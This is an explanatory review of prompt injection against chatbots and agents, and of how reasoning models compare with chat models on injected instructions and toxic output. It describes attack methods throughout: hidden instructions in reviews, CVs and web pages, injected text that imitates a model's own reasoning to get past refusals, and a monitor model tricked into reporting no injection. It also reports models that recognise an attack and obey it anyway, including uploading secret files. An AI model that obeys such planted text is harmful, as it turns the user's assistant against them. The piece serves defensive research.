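# Prompt injection and toxic output from reasoning models

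## How a chatbot comes to read an attacker's text, and what counts as toxic output

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The attack works when the model treats text it was only supposed to work on as an instruction. For example, a user asks a chatbot to translate a letter, and the chatbot instead follows an instruction in the letter. Security researchers have mostly worried about attackers who use this to steal private data or to take over an assistant that can send email and run code. An attacker can also use it more crudely, to make the chatbot insult or threaten its user.

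For abuse of that sort to appear, the model must accept an instruction that it was only meant to read, and then fail to refuse to write the abuse. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, complicate both steps, because the thinking could help the model detect the trick or give it another chance to make a mistake.

### How an application builds the input

A language model takes in text and repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). It has a single input, so the surrounding application has to join the job description, the question and the documents into one sequence.

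NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the example of a chatbot that answers financial questions. The model's input begins with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions, which here ask for short and helpful answers. It continues with the earlier turns of the conversation (a question about a company's net income and the chatbot's reply) and a new question about cash flow. The application then searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the new question and adds what it finds. The model receives all of this at once and writes the next reply. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. A chatbot that browses does much the same with web pages, and an email assistant does it with the inbox.

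Neither the developer nor the user wrote the passages that the application added, and the user often never sees them. This external text can come from anyone who can post a review, edit a page or send an email. Applications commonly resend the whole conversation with every new question, so an instruction from a web page added on the first turn may still be in the input on the fifth.

To keep the parts distinct, developers wrap each one in role tags, which mark the source of a passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe five roles: system, user, assistant (the model's own replies), the model's reasoning, and tool (anything the application fetched from outside). The system prompt outranks the user, and the model should use tool text as information, not follow it as instructions. Researchers call this ranking the instruction hierarchy. Its weakness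 is that the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark. Models learn in training to give the tags weight, but no separate mechanism enforces them. Ye and colleagues found that models rely largely on how a passage sounds, whatever its tag (they call this role confusion).

### One bad review

Suppose an online kitchenware shop has a chatbot on its product pages. In the system prompt, the developer tells the model to help customers, keep a friendly tone and summarise reviews fairly when asked. A customer looking at a kettle asks what other buyers think of it. The application pulls forty of the kettle's reviews from the database, pastes them into the model's input under the tool tag, and then calls the model.

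Thirty-nine of the forty reviews are about the kettle. In the fortieth, the reviewer complains about the lid, then asks any program summarising the page to end with a sentence praising pineapples. The model should treat that request as something odd that one buyer wrote, which it could mention or leave out. If the injection succeeds, the customer gets a decent summary (quick to boil, lid a bit loose) followed by a line praising pineapples. The reviewer only filled in the review form, without breaking into anything or speaking to the chatbot, and the customer asked an ordinary question.

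David C describes a similar case with higher stakes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. A recruiter uses a program that has a model score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Rossi, Michel and colleagues (2024) describe a milder case in *An Early Categorization of Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, where white text on a white page contains an instruction to reply only in emojis.

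If the reviewer asks for insults instead of pineapples, the steps before the model's reply (the form, the database lookup and the tag) stay the same. A line about pineapples breaks no rule the model has learned, so little stops it from complying once it treats the request as an instruction. Insults are harder to elicit because developers train chat models to avoid abusive language and the shop's system prompt specifies a friendly tone. The shop may also run an output filter, a separate classifier that checks each reply before the customer sees it.

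This is why the two failures need separate evidence. A test with pineapples measures only whether the model follows instructions in a review, and it may well overstate how often the same reviewer could get abuse. If the user openly asks for insults instead, the test measures only whether the model will write them, and a model that does badly might still ignore instructions in a review. Multiplying the two rates wouldn't reliably show how often a reviewer could get abuse, because the failures are probably not independent. A request for insults looks more suspicious than a request for pineapples, which might help the model spot it. But a model that has mistaken the review for the developer's instructions may also give it the same leeway over tone that a developer has.

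### Who attacks, and who gets hurt

A Twitter user had written of prompt injection in May 2022, but the name caught on only that September. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model, was supposed to translate a sentence into French but instead followed an instruction in the sentence to print a taunt, even when the prompt included a warning that the text might contain tricks. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022), Simon Willison, a programmer who builds software on such models, proposed calling this prompt injection. He took the name from SQL injection, an old attack on websites. It works when a careless site pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database runs that text as part of the command.

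Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions in one slot and the text to work on in another. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, on current designs. David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a complete fix that may never come. Rossi and colleagues note that Preamble, an AI safety company, had privately reported the weakness to OpenAI in May 2022, before Willison found it.

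In direct injection, the attacker is the chatbot's user, who types text meant to override the developer's instructions. For example, a customer might get the kettle chatbot to write limericks instead of discussing kettles. The harm in that case is minor and falls on the shop.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection. They argued that retrieving documents for a model blurs the line between data and instructions, and that an attacker can steer a chatbot without direct access to it by planting text where the application is likely to retrieve it. They found that when Bing Chat was open in the sidebar of Microsoft's browser, instructions on a web page could affect the model even if the user could not see them. They noted that an attacker can also email someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or get users to paste a snippet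 from a website into the chatbot. A short injection can also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere.

Here the attacker is a third party, and NIST notes that the person harmed is often the user. In the shop example, a customer who only asked about a kettle gets the insults. Researchers were not thinking much about abusive language when they classified these threats, though. Greshake and colleagues sorted them into information gathering, fraud, intrusion, malware, manipulated content and loss of availability. An insulting summary would presumably go under manipulated content, along with false summaries and hidden advertising.

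A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to break its safety rules. Usually the user writes it to get the forbidden output, and the people at risk are outside the conversation, such as whoever receives a harassing message. Willison (2024) complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* that people kept confusing the two terms. In his definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection requires an application that combines a developer's trusted text with somebody else's untrusted text, while a jailbreak targets the model's safety filters and doesn't require combining texts.

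Sources differ on how jailbreaks relate to prompt injection. Rossi and colleagues classify jailbreaks as direct injection. Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it impersonates a role with more authority. NIST defines a jailbreak as something the user does, but also lists jailbreaking among the techniques that a third party can place inside a document. An attack that produces abuse can be both. A review that gets the kettle chatbot to swear at customers reaches the chatbot as an injection and has the effect of a jailbreak.

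### What a reasoning model does differently

An ordinary chat model starts its answer immediately, while a reasoning model first writes out intermediate thinking, called a reasoning trace, which the user may or may not see. It then writes the answer with the trace as part of its input. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to turn a chat model into a reasoning model. Developers can train it to imitate written examples of step-by-step thinking (supervised fine-tuning), reward it for solving problems correctly (reinforcement learning), or train it on the output of a stronger reasoning model (distillation).

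Developers usually do this training to improve performance on mathematics, code and logic. Kini and colleagues point out that developers usually do nothing explicit to preserve the chat model's habits of refusing and staying civil, so those habits can drift. That is the reason for comparing matched pairs, each made up of a reasoning model and the chat model it came from. Comparing unrelated models cannot separate the effect of reasoning from their other differences.

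At the shop, the trace might record that the customer wants a summary, that most buyers like the kettle, and that one review contains a request about pineapples which did not come from the customer, and the model would then drop the request. Or the trace might list the pineapple sentence among the requirements for the answer, with a plan to include it. Without testing, both seem plausible. The trace also adds an exposure because it has its own role, whose conclusions, according to Ye and colleagues, the model is supposed to trust and act on. Text that passes for the model's own thinking would therefore carry unusual authority.

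A trace also makes toxic output harder to count, because the model may draft an insult while thinking and then leave it out of the reply. Kini and colleagues score only the final reply, so they would count this as clean. That is a sensible way to measure what reaches the customer, provided the application hides the trace.

### Toxic content and how researchers count it

Toxic content is insulting, threatening, hateful or otherwise abusive language. Much of the research has relied on a definition from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs the Perspective API, a free online service that scores text for toxicity from 0 to 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one of the kind that makes people leave a discussion, according to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). Hate speech is narrower, since it targets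 people for protected characteristics such as religion or ethnicity. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against assuming that a tool built to detect rudeness can also detect hate speech.

Most safety tests are about dangerous instructions, not toxic output. A typical item asks how to hide malicious code in a harmless-looking file, and the model passes if it refuses. In Kini and colleagues' table of what developers and researchers had tested, five of the eight entries for model reports included a safety evaluation and none covered toxicity. All eight related research papers covered safety, but only one covered toxicity. The table may slightly understate toxicity testing, since a safety test can include some requests for hate speech without reporting a toxicity figure. Still, a model's refusal to explain malware is weak evidence that it will refuse to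 write insults. Writing an insult takes no expertise, and the insult does harm as soon as somebody reads it. Abuse therefore suits indirect injection better than dangerous instructions do. A reviewer can hurt a stranger by making an insult appear on their screen, but gains little by showing them a bomb recipe.

The simplest measure in this field is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model did what the attacker wanted. If the pineapple line turns up in 26 of 100 summaries, the rate is 26%. The rate depends on how many tries the attacker gets and what the experimenters count as success. In a test on data theft, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model uploaded the file, which is stricter than counting any sign of willingness.

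Toxicity studies more often use two measures built on a score like Perspective's. Expected toxicity is essentially the average score of the replies, and toxicity probability is the chance that a reply scores 0.5 or more. The two measures can rank models differently. If one model gives nine replies that score 0.05 and one that scores 0.95, its average is 0.14 and its toxicity probability is 10%. A second model whose ten replies each score 0.45 has an average of 0.45 but a toxicity probability of zero. For a shop, the first model is probably worse, even though its average is far lower.

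The same metric name can also mean different things in different papers. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which supplied a widely used set of sentence openings for models to continue, drew 25 continuations per opening. It defines toxicity probability as the chance that at least one of the 25 has a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, and expected maximum toxicity as the average of the highest score in each batch. Both measures rise with the number of draws, as *Aya Model* (2024), the paper on a multilingual model, explains. If each continuation independently had a chance p of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would be 1 − (1 − p)^25, which reaches one half when p is still under 3%. Kini and colleagues define toxicity probability by a single continuation, so their percentages are not comparable with the older ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language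 Models* (2026) uses "toxicity probability" for an average score written as a percentage, which is closer to what Kini and colleagues call expected toxicity.

An attack success rate for data theft doesn't show whether a model would write abuse, and a toxicity score on sentence openings doesn't show whether it would follow an instruction placed in a review. A direct test of both would have to put the request for abuse in the external text and then score the model's output for toxicity.

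### What is wrong with the scores

Perspective has known faults. It scores a passage without its context, so a summary that quotes a furious review word for word could score as toxic even though the model did what the customer asked. Hartmann and colleagues cite work that found the service labelled counterspeech, replies that oppose hate, as hateful. The service also missed hatred that depends on background knowledge, so a politely worded hateful remark may go undetected.

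A less obvious problem is that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text, or perhaps 85 English words, according to research that Hartmann and colleagues cite. Jigsaw's documentation does not mention this limit. The sample toxicity prompt that Kini and colleagues print asks for about 150 words, so unless they split the replies before scoring, the later part of many replies may not have been scored. This limit would matter most for injected lines, which tend to come at the end of an otherwise normal answer, as in the pineapple example.

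Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of texts that was half toxic and half not, a mix unlike any real stream of replies. The score does not measure severity or the share of readers who would object, so 0.5 does not mean that half of them would. Researchers often use 0.5 as the cut-off, and sometimes 0.7, frequently without giving a reason.

The scores are also biased against some speakers. In Jigsaw's own early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) lists among the service's limits that it flags African American English, detects implicit toxicity poorly, and uses a single scale for something with several dimensions. Scores can vary widely between languages. Hartmann and colleagues report that a Hindi insult scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. An injection that made a chatbot produce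 insults in Hindi might therefore barely show up in the results.

Scores also drift over time because Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service without labelling the versions. When researchers rescored the sentence openings of *RealToxicityPrompts* with a later version, about 10,000 moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number labelled toxic. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 models on a well-known benchmark. Toxicity figures from 2021 and 2026 are therefore not comparable, even when the published methods look identical.

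Comparisons within one study are more reliable. If the same version scores a reasoning model and its chat-model counterpart in the same month, much of the error should affect both scores equally and cancel out, but it won't if the two models write differently. For example, a reasoning model that gives longer replies or quotes more of the source could get a different score without being any ruder. *Aya Model* therefore checked whether reply length correlated with the toxicity scores.

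The main alternative is to have another language model do the grading. The experimenters give this judge a definition of abuse along with the reply, and ask for a verdict. The judge can consider context, so it could in principle tell a quoted insult from a fresh one. But the result depends on the wording of the definition and on which model does the judging, so Hartmann and colleagues want researchers to publish the judge's settings and instructions. The judge may also be vulnerable to prompt injection, because it is a language model reading text that an attacker may have shaped. In 2022 Willison passed on an example in which a model was asked to detect injections in a text that included an instruction to report that there were none, and the model complied. Human graders avoid this problem, but few large studies will pay for them.

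The Perspective API is still running in early December 2026, but its last day is December 31, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to a replacement. It stopped taking new requests for access in February. After the shutdown, nobody will be able to use Perspective to rescore old replies or score replies from new models. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million snippets of text from 77 datasets, which can still serve as a baseline for comparing other classifiers.

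The possible replacements for Perspective also have problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open-source option, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and it covers seven languages to Perspective's eighteen. The model behind OpenAI's moderation service can change without notice while its name stays the same, which is how the drift problem first arose. Open models such as Llama Guard use a written policy as their definition of toxicity, so the hardest decision, what counts as toxic, falls to whoever writes the policy. Hartmann and colleagues found no available classifier with both a fixed version and a clear description of what it measures.

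## Why models obey text they were only meant to read

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, define an injection by its result. The attacker writes a string, x_adv. The application combines it with the trusted instruction, x_trusted, and the attack succeeds if

LLM(Combine(x_trusted, x_adv)) ≈ y_target

where y_target is an output of the attacker's choice. "Combine" covers whatever the application does to build the input, including any filtering of the external text and the tags it puts around it. For the kettle chatbot, x_trusted is the system prompt plus the customer's question, x_adv is the fortieth review, and y_target is a summary that ends by praising pineapples. An attacker who wants abuse has a looser target, since any of thousands of insults would do.

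The formula doesn't explain why the model complies. It might fail to register that the request came from a review, or it might register this and comply anyway. The output would look the same in either case. In earlier experiments, researchers swapped instructions between roles and often saw little change in the output. Ye and colleagues point out that such results can't distinguish between the two explanations, so they looked inside the models.

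### How a role probe works

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, which it updates at every layer. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict some property of the text from the hidden states. If the probe works on new text, the hidden states contain information about that property.

In real conversations, tags and style go together. User messages have user tags and read like questions, while reasoning has reasoning tags and reads like analysis. A probe trained to identify roles in real conversations, with the tags as labels, could therefore score perfectly by detecting questions, without picking up the tags at all.

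Ye and colleagues instead took 250 passages of ordinary web text, none of it dialogue. They wrapped a copy of each passage in the tags of each of five roles (system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool). They ran all 1,250 versions through the model and kept the hidden states of the passage tokens but not of the tags. Then they trained the probe to predict the role from these hidden states. For each token, the probe gives each role a probability, with the five adding up to one. The probability of the user role is the token's "userness", that of the tool role is its "toolness", and so on.

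Because every passage appears under every tag, its vocabulary, grammar and subject can't help the probe identify the role. Position could still have revealed it, because many reasoning models write their thinking before the answer, which puts text in the assistant role later in the input. Ye and colleagues added random filler to the other versions to make the positions similar. They also accepted a probe only if it identified roles correctly in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

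Without such care, a probe trained to detect injections can also learn other features of the conversation, as Kale and Vishwanath (2026) show in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*. They studied probes that flag whether an agent, a model that calls tools on a user's behalf, has just read an injection. In the usual training data, attacked and harmless examples also differ in how long the conversation has run and how much text the agent has read. A classifier that used only seven such statistics, with no access to the model, reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless case, so 0.5 is guessing. They then gave the standard probes the same moments of the same tasks without the injection. In applications the probes had seen in training, they still flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases.

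### Style against tags

Ye and colleagues first tried their probes on a short conversation about growing tomatoes, using gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. With the correct tags, the average reasoning score was 85% for the model's reasoning, 3% for the user's messages and 5% for the answers. The reasoning still scored 83% after they removed every tag, which should have left the probe with nothing to detect. When they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags, as if a user had pasted it in, the reasoning scored 85% for reasoning and only 2% for userness.

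They repeated the exercise with 200 real conversations and four open models, but moved the text from its proper tags to tool tags. A command hidden in a web page or a review creates the same mismatch, because it reads like a user's message but arrives from a tool. If tags alone determined these measures, userness would drop to about zero and toolness would rise to about 100%.

| Model | Userness under user tags | Userness under tool tags | Toolness under tool tags |
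|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text therefore kept 76 to 88% userness under tool tags. In gpt-oss-120b, the change of tag moved userness by only three points.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the model's internal representations). That seems a little too strong. Their probes learned to tell the tags apart on neutral web text, so the hidden states must carry some trace of the tag. The conversations show that style outweighs this trace when the two conflict. Whether the signal is weak or missing matters because developers might be able to strengthen a weak one through training, but would have to create a missing one.

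For the system role, position seems to matter the way style does for the other roles. In gpt-oss-20b, untagged text at the start of the input scored close to 100% for "systemness", and the score fell as the text went on. A correctly tagged system prompt that started 100 tokens in scored about 5%. Ye and colleagues also gave the model 160 inputs in which the system prompt and the user's instructions conflicted. The ratio of systemness to userness predicted whether the model would follow the user, with an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for a prediction from token counts. These results bear on direct injection, and they also suggest that a rule about friendly language at the end of a long system prompt might have less effect than the developer expects, though the test covered only one model.

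### From confusion to obedience

Ye and colleagues tested whether userness is connected to what models do by running 1,000 attacks on an agent built on gpt-oss-20b. The agent had to summarise a Wikipedia page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command was identical every time, but the text around it came from 212 templates, some of which attributed the command to a particular source. Ye and colleagues measured the userness of the command alone and grouped the attacks by it. In the group with the lowest userness, 2% of attacks succeeded, and the rate climbed almost steadily to 70% in the group with the highest.

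Some templates might be better attacks that also raise userness. Ye and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for the role stated in each template. Userness still predicted success, with a coefficient of 6.01 on the log-odds scale. By that estimate, ten extra points of userness multiply the odds of success by about 1.8 (e^0.6). But the templates also differed in formatting, which could affect userness and obedience separately. A more convincing test would alter the hidden states directly without changing the text.

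A second attack, in which the injected text imitated a model's own reasoning, provides better causal evidence. The tested models relied on the imitation as they are meant to rely on their own reasoning. Ye and colleagues tested six OpenAI models on 313 harmful requests. The models complied with the bare requests and with standard jailbreaks at most 4% of the time, but about 60% of attacks succeeded when the imitation was added. When another model rewrote the imitations to remove their style but keep the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

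The probe scores moved in the same direction. In gpt-oss-20b, the imitations averaged 79% on the reasoning score, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rewritten versions. The quality of the argument made little difference to the success rate, which was 60% for plainly absurd justifications and 63% for plausible ones. This small gap is hard to explain if the models were judging the argument as someone else's claim.

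However, the balance between style and tags can vary. In *I Think, Therefore I Attack*, Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) tested injected imitations of reasoning on other open models and found that the effect of reasoning tags depended on the model.

None of these experiments tested for abuse. The attackers wanted forbidden information or an uploaded file. To produce toxic output, a model must accept an instruction from external text and then fail to refuse it. The upload tests mostly concern the first failure. The imitated reasoning also got past refusals, so a single piece of text might cause both. One could reasonably expect something similar for insults, though how a model handles dangerous requests is only weak evidence of whether it would refuse to produce abuse.

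Ye and colleagues also speculate that, if role boundaries are soft, the tone of a web page could influence the model's own tone without any command. In their example, an enthusiastic product page makes an assistant more enthusiastic and so more likely to recommend a purchase. By the same logic, a page of angry kettle reviews could produce a ruder summary even if no reviewer intended it. An experiment that counts only obeyed commands would not detect this effect.

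### Models that register an attack and obey it anyway

Ye and colleagues think the failure lies in perception. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, found signs that it can also happen later. They trained probes on eight open models, from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.98 on attacks, applications and system prompts all absent from their training. The models apparently had information about the injection before they wrote their first token, yet several often obeyed it.

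For one of them, Qwen3-8B, Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which the agent had read an injection and the probe had flagged it. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) reports that in 47% of these turns the model's reasoning explicitly recognised the risk, but its next action did nothing to guard against it. In another 31% the reasoning never discussed the risk. An agent that takes no defensive step doesn't always carry out the attack, but the 47% figure suggests that recognising the risk may not be enough to protect it.

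This doesn't refute role confusion, because a probe for exposure tests whether an injection is present, while a role probe tests whose voice the text resembles. A model could represent a command both as suspicious and as the user's. Dong and colleagues' high scores should also be discounted somewhat, since Kale and Vishwanath built their standard probe with the same pipeline and found that it relied partly on position and length. Even so, it ranked real attacks above the matched harmless moments with a median AUROC of 0.87, so part of the signal does come from the injection. When a model writes in its reasoning that a passage looks like an attack, misperception doesn't easily explain what it does next. Role confusion is probably only part of the explanation, at least for Qwen3-8B.

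Gupta and Tembey, of the security company Operant AI, compared five internal signals on two other open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B. They gave each model 2,000 injections and 1,000 harmless inputs, then separated the injections it had obeyed from those it had not. PIShield, a probe trained to spot injections, was better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. Gupta and Tembey suggest that blatant injections are easy for a model to recognise and to reject.

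Gupta and Tembey's version of the role probe distinguished successful attacks from harmless inputs better than it distinguished failed ones, as role confusion would predict. On the Qwen model, the AUROC was 0.82 for successful attacks and 0.63 for failed ones. On Gemma the gap was small, at 0.80 against 0.76. A measure of how far the model's attention had moved from the user's task to the external text did better than the probe, scoring 0.95 on Qwen and 0.89 on Gemma. The probe results only loosely support Ye and colleagues, because the adapted probe measured resemblance to the system role, while theirs measured resemblance to the user. Gupta and Tembey had also replaced some failed attacks with stronger ones, and they caution that the signals may partly reflect wording or length.

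### Is resistance only memory?

Many models do resist ordinary injections, and Ye and colleagues consider two explanations. A model might detect that a command comes from a tool, and it should then ignore the command however the attacker words it. Or it might have memorised what attacks look like, so that a new kind of attack should get through. They conclude that current models rely on memorised attack patterns.

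The agent experiment by Ye and colleagues is the best evidence that models don't reliably recognise tool text as tool text. Ordinary injections succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where the rate was 26%. When the page also contained imitated reasoning, success rose to between 56 and 70% on all the models, even though the user's request had warned about hidden commands. A model that reliably recognised tool text should have resisted both attacks. Ye and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human testers and adaptive attacks came close to 100% success on models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

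In their results, user-style text under tool tags scored 85% userness in gpt-oss-120b and 88% in gpt-oss-20b. Yet nearly all the ordinary injections failed against the larger model, while a quarter succeeded against the smaller one. Something other than role perception must account for most of that difference. Memorised patterns would explain it, but so would a more general caution, such as a habit of checking whether an instruction serves the user's request. That habit could work on unfamiliar wording, and it is not one of the two explanations that Ye and colleagues consider.

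A public competition is a harder test of whether models just remember known attacks, because participants invented new ones as they went. According to *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Remembered phrases seem unlikely to stop 99.5% of attempts by people trying to get around them. But many attempts were probably poor or repetitive, and even a low success rate leaves a model exposed to repeated attacks. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance, 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Every model failed at least once. Some strategies also worked on 21 of the 41 target behaviours and across several model families, which looks more like a shared weakness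 than separate gaps in what each model remembers.

Dong and colleagues offer a clue about how resistant models differ. Their three most resistant models, Gemma-4-31B, GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3, obeyed 1.6% of injections on average, compared with 13.6% for the other five. The researchers asked each model to judge 128 statements about its situation, then checked which judgements best matched the probe's scores. For the resistant three, the best match was a statement about whether injected instructions were affecting what the model was about to do. For the others, it was usually a statement about the text itself, such as that a tool output contained a directive. This suggests a kind of resistance that depends on linking the warning to the next action, though Dong and colleagues acknowledge that, with only eight models, this is a hypothesis.

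The claim about memory is therefore plausible for the models that Ye and colleagues tested, but unproven for the most resistant ones. They probed four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and ran the 1,000-attempt experiment on the smallest. GLM-5.2 and Kimi-K3 are much larger, at 753 billion and 2.8 trillion parameters, but their weights are public, so researchers could run role probes on them too. If injected commands had low userness in these models, that would be evidence that the models really perceive roles. High userness despite the 1.6% obedience rate would mean that they resist in some other way.

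### What a reasoning trace adds

A reasoning model writes a trace before it answers. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, write the probability of getting trace z and then answer y from input x as

P(z, y | x) = P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

This is the chance of the trace times the chance of the answer given that trace. The same input can lead to many different traces, so the overall chance of an answer is the sum over all of them:

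P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

Zhou and colleagues use this to train models to reach correct answers, but the same sum works for toxic ones. It becomes manageable if we sort the traces into those that accept the injected instruction and those that don't. Suppose that a review asks the kettle chatbot for insults, and that 2% of traces accept the request. A toxic reply follows 60% of the accepting traces and 1% of the others. All of these numbers are invented. The chance of a toxic reply is then

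0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0218, or about 2.2%.

If the reviewer finds a wording that 30% of traces accept, and nothing else changes, the chance becomes

0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.187, or 18.7%.

Now suppose the developer trains the model to refuse abuse more firmly, so that only 10% of accepting traces lead to a toxic reply:

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.037, or 3.7%.

The developer has cut toxic output by four fifths, but the model is no better at ignoring instructions in reviews. The same reviewer could still make it write about pineapples, or make false claims about the kettle, as often as before.

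In the first case, nearly half of the toxic replies (0.98 of the 2.18 percentage points) come from traces that never accepted the instruction. Attributing the whole 2.2% to the injection would overstate its effect almost twofold, so this kind of test needs harmless reviews for comparison. The 60% rate applies only after a trace has accepted the request from a review, so a test in which the user openly asks for insults can't measure it.

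An ordinary chat model answers directly, with no traces to sum over. Zhou and colleagues stress that the chance of an answer after thinking is a different quantity from the chance without thinking, even for the same model. Thinking could raise or lower both the share of accepting traces and the rate of abuse that follows them, so the formula doesn't show whether thinking makes the model safer.

Kini and colleagues use the same factorisation to explain how reasoning training could change a model's behaviour. They split the total change into a change in the traces and an average change in the answers given a trace, and note that the change in traces alone can account for a large total. In the example, the rise from 2.2% to 18.7% came only from a change in the share of accepting traces. But traces can change a lot without much effect on the replies. Training could make traces three times as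 long, for instance, without changing the share that accepts injected instructions. Kini and colleagues therefore call their measure of change diagnostic, not causal.

The sum also accounts for imitated reasoning. In Ye and colleagues' example, the model's own trace adopts the conclusion of the injected text, so the attack works by making such traces more common.

Estimating the share of accepting traces in a real model is hard. A researcher could read the traces and count, but Dong and colleagues' 634 turns show how traces can be misclassified. Where the reasoning never mentioned the injection, a reader could easily count the trace as "not accepted", although the model might still obey. Where the reasoning identified the risk but the next action did not reflect it, the trace would look like a refusal.

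## Experiments comparing reasoning and non-reasoning models under injection

To test whether reasoning helps against prompt injection, most researchers send the same attacks to a reasoning model and a similar chat model and compare the attack success rates, without examining the reasoning traces. This can't show where a model went wrong, but it could help the kettle shop decide whether replacing its chat model with a reasoning model would make the fortieth review more or less dangerous. These experiments mostly concern the first of the two failures, obeying the injected instruction.

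### Three pairs of models and 35 probes

Krishna, Rastogi and Galinkin (2025), in *Weakest Link in the Chain*, compared three reasoning models with three chat models from the same families (DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama). They used garak, a toolkit that sends a model known attacks and automatically checks the replies. Krishna and colleagues ran 35 garak tests, called probes (unrelated to the linear probes that read hidden states), in seven categories on all six models. They sampled each probe three times and counted an attack as successful only if the reply fully complied.

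Overall, attacks succeeded 42.5% of the time against the reasoning models and 45.5% against the chat models. The categories differ far more than that.

| Category | Probes | Chat models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically refined jailbreaks | 1 | 30.8% | 63.0% |
| Appended suffixes | 1 | 7.7% | 29.9% |
| Role-play jailbreaks | 17 | 37.6% | 41.5% |
| Terminal control codes | 2 | 49.4% | 53.2% |
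| Generic prompt injection | 6 | 67.4% | 58.2% |
| Requests for malware | 4 | 84.4% | 65.5% |
| Malicious web scripts | 4 | 33.1% | 4.4% |

The overall average depends on how many probes each category contains, and nearly half of the probes are role-play jailbreaks. If every category counts equally, the averages are 45.1% for the reasoning models and 44.4% for the chat models, so the reasoning models' advantage disappears. I would not rely on the three-point gap, because a change of weighting can reverse it.

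Several of the categories also have little to do with injection. Malware requests, for example, test whether a model will write harmful code when someone openly asks for it. Jailbreaks typed by the user are also a separate subject. Reasoning models have resisted them better than chat models in some tests and less well in others.

The six generic injection probes come closest to the question here. They contain text meant to override the system prompt or the surrounding instructions, and the reasoning models resisted them somewhat better (58.2%, compared with 67.4% for the non-reasoning models). Krishna and colleagues don't describe a scenario in which the text appears in a third party's document, so this looks like evidence about direct injection. The reasoning models' advantage also looks less impressive when the results are broken down by model family.

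| Attack | Family | Chat model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic injection | DeepSeek | 52.0% | 52.6% |
| Generic injection | Llama | 82.0% | 68.0% |
| Generic injection | Qwen | 68.1% | 54.1% |
| Appended suffix | DeepSeek | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| Appended suffix | Llama | 23.1% | 0.0% |
| Appended suffix | Qwen | 0.0% | 42.3% |

The whole improvement on generic injection comes from the Llama and Qwen pairs, which are less well matched than the DeepSeek pair. The Llama pair is a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta and a 49-billion-parameter one from NVIDIA, so they differ in both size and the company that did the later training. In the Qwen pair, the chat model is a version specialised for writing code. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 are the same size and much more closely related, and R1, the reasoning model, does half a point worse than V3.

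Even the DeepSeek pair may not be a clean comparison. Krishna and colleagues date V3 to December 2024, before R1's release in January 2025, but they link to a revision of V3 labelled 0324. If they tested that revision, the chat model was probably newer than R1 and may have had extra training that R1 lacked.

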